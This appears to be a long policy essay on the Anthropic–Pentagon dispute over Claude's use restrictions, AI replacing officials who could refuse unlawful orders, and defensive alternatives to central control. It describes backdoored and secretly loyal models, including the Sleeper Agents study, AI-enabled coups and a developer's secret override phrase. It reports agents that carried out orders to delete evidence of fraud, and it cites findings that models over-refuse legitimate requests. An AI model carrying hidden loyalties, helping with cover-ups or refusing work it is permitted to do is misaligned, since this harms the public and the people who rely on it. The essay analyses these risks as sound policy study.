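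The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* pointed out in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses Palantir to track down migrants, and that Amodei's products could therefore help strengthen autocracy at home. The article gives no example of the agency using Claude for this, and accepts that Anthropic's partnership with Palantir does not fundamentally contradict his stated limits, but that is partly because the limits are narrow. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans may not protect migrants, and a company that objects to surveillance can still profit from a partner that supplies it.

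The partnership also caused trouble with the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with him, still cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Yet a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask someone.

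### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had relaxed its rules for them. By January 2026 its rules allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 had awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

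The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for refusing to allow Claude's use in autonomous killing and in surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, a technical judgement that could change as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about what the law should be, which an elected government has a stronger claim to make.

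On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as dangerous to the military, or treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without the restrictions.

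Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred all military suppliers, including caterers, from using Claude even for routine work such as accounting.

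The talks continued. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received formal notice of the label the same day.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had invoked two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The older statute, section 3252, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged its use, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, in a trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9 March.

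| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the government retaliate against speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set the label aside | The label stands |

The courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March, the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other label. According to Fox News (2026), the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

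Lin's August ruling depended on how the government had justified its actions. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In court, the government offered no evidence for this and stopped relying on it, arguing instead that a future version could contain hidden changes and that it could no longer trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and applied a law meant for saboteurs too broadly. She also noted that officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model while calling the company a threat. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

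The appeals court read the 2018 act more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

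Katsas and Rao were right that the Pentagon depends on model versions it has not yet seen. But their reading could cover any developer, because all developers train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors, although the trade association had supported Anthropic in court.

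The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can stand as interpretations of different laws. But they conflict on why the government acted, and only a higher court can resolve that conflict.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court or the Pentagon lifts the label, the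 military can keep Claude out of its systems.

Congress could also change the rule. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under discussion in July would ban labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier, but it could not use the label to punish the refusal.

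### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", with some restrictions. The extract it published bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes.

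These clauses mostly commit the Pentagon to obey rules that already bind it. The weapons clause depends on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, a clause that forbade only what the policy forbids would allow more too.

A prohibition works differently. Suppose the Pentagon wants an AI model to trace the movements of millions of Americans using location records from data brokers, and the courts have not decided whether that is legal:

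| Contract wording | While the law is unsettled | If the law later allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed, if Pentagon lawyers think it is legal | Allowed |
| Compliance with the law as it stood at signing | Depends on how a court would have read the old law | Still depends on the old law |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden |

OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen its contract. The contract extract supports this best for weapons, because it cites the directive by its date, January 2023. It gives no similar cut-off date for the surveillance laws.

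After public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on 2 March. The new clause bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, and OpenAI said that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The clause is much closer to what Anthropic wanted, but it still refers to applicable law. Because it bars only intentional surveillance, an agency that collects Americans' messages while targeting foreigners could say that it did not intend to watch the Americans.

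OpenAI also kept more technical control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involves employees with security clearances. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in the deal as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business Anthropic had lost. Like a trained refusal, the software may miss a harmful use if the request looks harmless and doesn't reveal its purpose. A cleared employee might notice more but could not tell the public. Even so, OpenAI may be more able to detect a breach of its terms than Anthropic was, although its terms are weaker.

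### Google's change of principles

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

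The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed both exclusions from its principles. Two senior executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security. By December Google's Gemini model was available on GenAI.mil, the platform at the centre of Anthropic's dispute.

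Google's AI principles were a guideline, because nobody outside the company could enforce them. In 2018 staff had enforced a similar limit by threatening to leave, but that works only while the company needs those employees more than it needs the customer. Google kept its limit for less than seven years, which is short compared with the decades a weapons programme can last.

Anthropic's bans were contract terms, which can stay in force even if the law changes, and the company kept them under much greater pressure. But its managers chose those terms and could drop them in the next contract.

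### Who should decide

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. In a post reproduced in Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives".

Hegseth's officials also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that the government's lawyer warned at the appeals hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military that had built its systems around Claude would then be in a weak position to refuse them.

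The Pentagon's spokesman also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, both of which Anthropic had forbidden. If so, the bans would have restricted it little. But the two sides could still disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide.

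Anthropic replies that it never asked to command anyone. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the company had not objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic knows better than its customer where its product fails and was only choosing what to sell, like a parachute maker that won't certify its product above a certain weight.

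Anthropic's argument for a right to refuse must also hold for companies with other values. If another supplier's chief executive opposed defending an ally and banned the military from using its model in that defense, many of Anthropic's supporters would be alarmed, but the supplier would be exercising the same right.

A company's refusal to allow some military uses is less alarming while several companies sell comparable models, because the Pentagon can buy from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many to choose from. If only one company had a model the military needed, its refusal would be much closer to a veto. The government could then try to use the Defense Production Act, but it is doubtful whether that law lets officials force a company to change its product.

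The democratic argument therefore justifies ending the contract, but not telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, because the military can still choose its own tools if, for example, its food supplier uses Anthropic's software.

### What a refusal can achieve

A refusal prevents an abuse only if every capable supplier refuses. Suppose four companies have models good enough for a particular use, and each has a 90% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, it falls to 6%. If an open-weight model can do the job, refusals can't prevent the use, because the government can download the model without asking.

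Punishing one company for refusing a demand makes others less likely to refuse it, because they will know the consequences. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. Lin's ruling removed the broadest of these measures, but after the appeals ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

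Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI, but it made a private contract negotiation public, and the criticism that followed led OpenAI to strengthen its terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so managers at both companies know that some of their staff care about these limits. The lawsuits also forced the government to disclose its reasons, which one judge found too weak to justify its actions.

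These effects depend on a company being willing to lose money and on the dispute becoming public. A supplier that quietly accepts "all lawful uses" leaves no public record of a dispute. And if officials had already copied a model onto a classified network, they could keep using that copy after the company refused.

Congress could instead write the two prohibitions into law. They would then bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it built itself, and elected officials would have made the decision, as Hegseth says they should. A law would also let inspectors with security clearances check classified systems that a supplier cannot see. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal can delay some uses and make them more controversial, but determined officials can look for another supplier.

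## Unlawful orders when AI replaces soldiers and officials

A ruler who wants to break the law needs people to draw up the list of names, write the orders, drive the trucks and guard the cells, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. AI could do much of this work, and it would refuse only if someone had designed it to.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee of eight announced that it had taken over the Soviet Union because President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill. In fact the plotters were holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded almost every armed person in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, defied them from the parliament building. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect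 him.

The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was supposed to lead the assault, refused to take part. The head of the air force opposed the coup, and some tank crews had already joined the defenders. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The assault never took place, and the defence minister withdrew his troops on 21 August.

Refusal was only one reason the coup failed. The plotters were also indecisive and had missed their chance to arrest Yeltsin. After a failed coup, every officer has a reason to say he disobeyed. Still, the plotters lost while nominally in charge of the army, the police and the secret service, which is hard to explain if orders alone were enough to make those forces act.

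Rulers can sometimes get around a refusal by finding someone more willing. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and his army took part in the massacre under other commanders.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing, and the ruler cannot replace them. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the order goes through about 90% of the time, because copies with the same training will probably all decide alike. Real officials influence each other, which makes the gap smaller. But if the model refuses, the ruler cannot simply switch to a copy that will obey.

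### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about coups that need very little human help. They identify three things that would make one more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. He could present each replacement as a way to save money, and the staff who left would include those most likely to object.

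A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone but secretly serves one person or group. An executive or engineer at an AI developer could train the loyalty into a model before the army or civil service bought it. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can hide a behaviour of this general kind. Their model wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Lasting loyalty to a person would be much harder to build than a reaction to a date.

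Exclusive access would let a few people use the strongest AI to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design weapons while everyone else had weaker models. A company's leaders could have this advantage for months before releasing a model.

A model that refuses unlawful orders helps mainly against open loyalty to a leader. Outsiders could find hidden loyalties only by inspecting how developers train their models. Several parts of government would need strong AI of their own to prevent any one group from having exclusive access to it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so these risk factors come from reasoning about what past coups required.

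### Automating an official's judgement

Bullock and colleagues use the term "artificial discretion" for judgement that an agency hands over to software. With older AI, they think this is safe only for simple, repetitive decisions. In harder cases, they think the software should gather information and leave the decision to a person. A more general AI could become an "artificial bureaucrat" that does an official's whole job. For example, a group of AI agents might replace a policy analyst, with one reading the regulations, another checking the case law and a third contacting outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject their combined recommendation.

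Elected leaders often complain that officials ignore their instructions, and Bullock and colleagues list more reliable obedience among the possible benefits of AI. It would be a benefit when the instructions are lawful. But officials bring their own morals and loyalties to the job, and it is unclear whether AI can reproduce these. A court also cannot punish an AI as it would a person. If many agencies use the same model, one bad decision can spread through all of them.

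Requiring a human's final approval may not help much. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that military AI agents can make human judgement ineffective even where people remain involved, because the agents take the initiative and interpret the information. The same could happen in a police department. If an agent chooses the suspects, selects the evidence and writes the summary, the officer who signs the arrest order can check little more than whether the summary makes sense.

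Suppose a US president orders the detention of 2,000 people who are protesting peacefully in Washington. An AI system identifies them, writes the paperwork, directs the officers and assigns the cells. It could make the arrests itself if the police had suitable robots. At least three kinds of safeguard might stop the detentions.

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes government work should have to refuse illegal orders, and should also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Three of the four researchers work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

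*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contrasts an AI agent that follows the law with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only when breaking it might get the boss into trouble. The paper borrows an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who imagined a president ordering the commandos of SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but that threat would not deter a team of AI henchmen.

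Lawsuits after the event might not work either. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deprive a disrespectful prisoner of his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. He could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. But the relevant federal law allows lawsuits only against a "person", so he could not sue an AI warden. The state might be immune, and the warden would have deceived the medical staff, so he might have nobody to sue.

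Under the proposal, the law would give AI agents duties but not rights. Legislators would choose a core set of laws, such as the Constitution and the main criminal statutes. Current models can read legal texts and reason about them, so programmers would not have to translate these laws into code. An agency could use an agent only after showing that the agent had passed a test of obedience to the law, and Congress could refuse to fund any agent that failed. Government AI agents could also refuse to work with agents that lacked a certificate.

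If the president ordered the detention of peaceful protesters, a law-following AI system would look for evidence that each one had committed a crime. It would find none and refuse, because the First Amendment protects peaceful assembly. The president could still ask human officers to detain the protesters, but they could refuse too.

A president could target protesters without openly ordering their detention. An aide could request a list of everyone in the square with an outstanding warrant or an expired visa, then send officers to arrest them. Many of those arrests might be lawful individually, so an AI agent that saw only one would have no more reason to refuse than an agent handling a politically motivated tax audit. American law restricts prosecutions that single people out for their political views, but defendants rarely prove that they were singled out.

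*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that requires US national-security AI to follow the law and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The two requirements conflict when the person controlling the AI gives an unlawful order. The memorandum is also a weak limit on the president, since he can replace it.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic already trains its Claude models on a document with a similar aim, which it published in January 2026. Claude's constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with such efforts.

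*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) quotes the instruction in Anthropic's constitution that Claude should refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, remains accountable to others, and is acting openly. An absolute rule also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

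This standard is broader than the law. It could lead Claude to refuse the aide's request for a list if Claude could tell what the list was for. But it is also vaguer, and Anthropic can rewrite it without anyone else's approval.

The constitution covers only Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* objects that the document therefore does not govern the version of Claude in military use, where a soldier's right to refuse would matter most.

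### What tests of refusal have found

Several recent experiments test whether models refuse harmful or illegal requests, but none of those described here puts a model in a government chain of command and gives it an unlawful order.

The study closest to a military setting is by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), who gave eight models 322 prompts seeking help with violations of the laws of war, such as attacks on civilians. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best more than 98%. It warns that these refusals are fragile and may not hold in a long conversation or when a model works with little supervision. The requests were also openly illegal, and an official who wanted help would probably phrase them more carefully.

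*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether AI agents would help a company cover up fraud and violence. The results depended heavily on the developer. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always refused, while Grok 4 refused half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the illegal instructions in eight attempts out of ten, Gemini 3 Pro in nine, and the Chinese model GLM 4.7 in all of them. All of these models have successors, but a government that wanted an obedient model could clearly have found one.

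Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, examined requests for help with gaining power. They gave 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, 576 requests in which the user wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take it from them. For comparison, they added 192 requests that models often refuse for other reasons. On average, the models refused:

| Request | Share refused |
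|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a society | 41.3% |

The models were therefore more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still helped with most attempts to take power from a society. That is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests mentioned no illegal methods and people often compete for power legitimately. The models also answered with their reasoning switched off, and might have answered differently with it on. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of a model refusing to help it take power roughly doubled. This is encouraging for automated agencies, where many orders would come from other AI systems.

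### Consent from the legislature

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* acknowledges that law-following AI would not prevent the use of loopholes, because exploiting a gap in the law is legal by definition. It proposes that Congress ban AI from certain government work unless a new law approves the particular system. The ban might cover criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home.

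The heads of US government departments already need Senate confirmation. If a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who is in charge.

To get a system approved, the president would send Congress a description of it, its test results, its safeguards, and the people and purposes it was for. Congress could add conditions and would vote on the approval as ordinary legislation. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who deliberately helped them. Agencies could build and test prototypes without approval.

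If Congress had not approved the president's detention system, the officials who switched it on would be breaking the law before they detained anyone. If Congress had approved it, the approval could forbid the system from selecting people at a protest for arrest and require it to report large groups of arrests to Congress. Either condition would make the aide's plan harder. But Congress would be judging the system in advance, not each order it later received.

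The proposal would also exempt some narrow AI (software built for one task) because it is less likely to replace many officials. Depending on the wording, the exemption could cover facial recognition, which seems to have helped Chinese police reduce unrest without replacing most officers. Congress could avoid this by basing the exemption on the software's purpose as well as how general it is.

The most obvious objection is that Congress struggles to pass laws at all. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a new congressional office to assess AI, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. That would help members understand a system but would not make them willing to oppose a president from their own party. A president could also veto an attempt to withdraw an approval, but if every approval expired after a year or two, the president would have to persuade Congress to renew it.

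### An off switch outside the president's control

The off switch that Amodei would give judges or a legal panel could work for a system that detains people as well as for weapons. Its holders would have to be people the president could not easily dismiss, and how many of them must agree matters a lot.

Suppose that five officials hold the switch. Each has an 80% chance of trying to stop an abuse and a 2% chance of trying to stop a lawful operation by mistake, and they decide independently. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

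| Officials needed to stop the system | Chance of stopping an abuse | Chance of stopping a lawful operation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any three | 94% | 0.008% |
| All five | 33% | Almost zero |

Requiring three officials looks best here, unless the president appointed four of the officials. Those four might all make the same choice, and the calculation would no longer hold.

Police could arrest 2,000 protesters in an afternoon, so the officials would need an automatic warning whenever the system received an order to detain more than, say, 50 people. They would also need a way to suspend detentions without switching off the software that handles emergency calls, because otherwise they would hesitate to act.

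A stop command won't work if the police can disconnect the switch. Engineers could instead make the system stop unless the officials kept renewing a digital permission, as Buterin proposes for AI chips. But even with daily renewal, the system could keep running until that day's permission ran out. Amodei also suggests training the systems to respond to court orders and laws. A judge could then stop the detentions directly, as long as the system could verify that the order was real and nobody blocked its delivery.

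### Unjust laws and mistaken readings

All three safeguards depend on the law, or the people who make and interpret it, being on the protesters' side. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an early post about the idea, objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. German history supports the objection, since an emergency decree in February 1933, issued under powers in the constitution, suspended freedom of assembly and let the police hold people without charge. A law-following system might have detained the protesters where some human officers would have refused out of conscience.

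*Law-Following AI 1* answers such worries by proposing that an AI follow a chosen set of laws, not every law. Legislators could choose mainly laws that protect people from the state. O'Keefe and colleagues also do not want the law to be an AI's only limit, and they leave room for moral reasoning. But these replies work only while the people choosing the laws want to protect citizens. If a legislature turns tyrannical, an AI needs some standard outside the law, like the one in Claude's constitution.

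Current models do not apply such a standard well. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that deserved an exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests and discussed the problem with the rule in 57.5% of cases, so they often refused even after recognising the problem. Refusing to help someone get around an unjust rule is different from enforcing it, but the results suggest that training a model to respect the law can make it too respectful.

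A model may also misread the law. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, but OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades by spring 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Exam questions supply the facts, however, while an AI system may get them from the official who gives the order. If the president's aide falsely reports that the protesters are armed, the system may apply the law correctly and still detain innocent people. It would need other evidence, such as camera footage, and a rule against acting on the aide's word alone.

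Honest lawyers also disagree about what the law requires. The workshop discussed whether an AI should follow the exact words of a law or its purpose, which can give opposite answers. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule. That should work fairly well for arrests at protests, because judges have decided many such cases, but many rules that bind the president never reach a court. The president might also produce a memo from the attorney general calling the detentions legal. Any president could get such a memo if the AI always deferred to them, but an AI that sometimes rejected them would be overruling the government's own lawyers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that a court might see this as interfering with the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments against that view.

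Human officials misread the law too, and a wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrongful arrest. But a model that handled a million lawful orders a day and wrongly refused one in a thousand would create 1,000 disputes daily. The system would therefore need a quick way to refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer or judge. A delay could lead to deaths if the order is to rescue a hostage, though it would do little harm if the order is to detain peaceful protesters.

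### Who controls a machine that can refuse

People who decide what an AI refuses gain power over everyone who depends on it. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to a developer's own values as the basis for refusals. They cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Citizens can at least vote for the people who write laws. But a developer would still control how the model learned those laws, and could add a secret phrase that made it ignore them.

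Amodei accepts that AI companies need more internal checks than ordinary firms. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. Because Anthropic set up the trust itself, it only partly addresses this worry. Outside evaluators could look for hidden loyalties in models, and an agency could have models from several developers check one another. If the government trained the model itself, the evaluators would also have to be independent of the president.

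Safety researchers have a different concern, which is that an AI able to refuse its operators may be harder to correct if its training has gone wrong. However, a model can refuse a task without resisting the people who want to stop or retrain it. Claude's constitution takes roughly this approach, allowing Claude to decline to help but not to lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to prevent legitimate human oversight.

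A president who controls the training can still retrain the system until it obeys, so the rules have to limit who may change the model. Congress could approve one version of the detention system, allow security updates, and require a new vote on any change to what the system refuses to do. Engineers could still shut it down at once if it behaved dangerously.

An AI that obeys every order might not be safer for the ruler either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, because he can no longer easily use people to control it. He would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have helped him stop it if its training had gone wrong.

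## Defensive technology and resilience as alternatives to central control

If a country's computers were hard to hack, its government would have less reason to block AI models that can hack, control who uses them, or carry out mass surveillance. Some people therefore want to concentrate on making attacks fail, ideally with tools that citizens and small organisations can run themselves.

### Buterin's d/acc

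Buterin, who proposed the AI chips that need regular signatures, set out this approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after Andreessen published his manifesto. He agrees that technology has made life far better and that delaying it is harmful, but he also cares about its direction. Because some technologies make it easier to attack people while others help people defend themselves, he wants to speed up the defensive ones, especially those that work without a powerful central authority. He calls this "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

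Buterin thinks people are freer as well as safer when defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains make it hard to invade, which has helped it survive while leaving much of its power with local governments. But mountains don't guarantee freedom, since Albania is also mountainous and had one of Europe's harshest dictatorships for more than four decades.

He gives examples from several fields:

| Field | Defence | Control it could replace |
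|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Browsers that stop a web app from reading the rest of the computer | Violating people's privacy to catch individual hackers |
| Biology | Air filters, cheap tests, and vaccines that local labs can make | Lockdowns and vaccine mandates |
| Information | Community Notes on the social network X | Censorship |

Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts. The software displays the corrections that people from across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to decide what is true. But people on opposing sides may not agree on how to correct the most divisive falsehoods, so these can go unanswered.

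In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin explains why he wants to combine defence, decentralisation and acceleration. If people spread AI widely but neglect defence, they remain exposed to attack until somebody takes power as their protector. If they rely on a central authority, that authority may be the danger, or may be wrong. He criticises the World Health Organization, for example, for taking years to acknowledge that covid spreads through the air. If people try to stop progress, those who continue anyway gain an advantage.

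In the two-risk model from the discussion of blocking power, which uses invented numbers, the best level of government control was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the total risk was 2%. If better defences halved the risk of catastrophe at every level of control, the total risk in percent would be 2(1 − *s*)² + 4*s*², where *s* is the level of control. The best level of control would then fall to 1/3 and the total risk to 1.33%, so these defences would justify weaker control but not its removal.

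Buterin found one objection to his first essay especially compelling. Secure software and clean indoor air could take decades to spread, and superintelligence might arrive within a few years. In that case, he would start by making people legally liable for harm, and would use his chip scheme to gain a year or two if that was not enough. He considers both measures temporary because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

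One of Buterin's ideas is to hold the owners of computers or laboratories liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to do that in July, Hugging Face would have had to pay under this rule. The rule would give owners a strong reason to improve their security, but it would be hard on a small hospital that can't fix its supplier's software. Buterin has a stake in the wider programme, since many of the defences he recommends use cryptography and blockchains, which his industry builds.

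### The resilience argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a different view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them. Each step can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

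Some advocates of resilience want it to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. A resilient society can absorb an attack or accident and recover from it. For example, a hospital with good backups and practice at working on paper can keep treating patients after hackers shut down its computers, whichever AI model the hackers used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. If a government lets only three companies build advanced models and superintelligence never arrives, it will have made those companies very powerful without any benefit to the country.

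In November 2026, they developed this position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and habit. They reject the view that superintelligence will sweep these obstacles away. They say many AI executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe.

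Kapoor and colleagues equally reject defending the status quo, which means treating existing professions and rules as fixed and making AI fit around them. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, an enthusiast might expect AI to cure nearly every disease quickly, and a defender of the status quo might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask how to make them faster.

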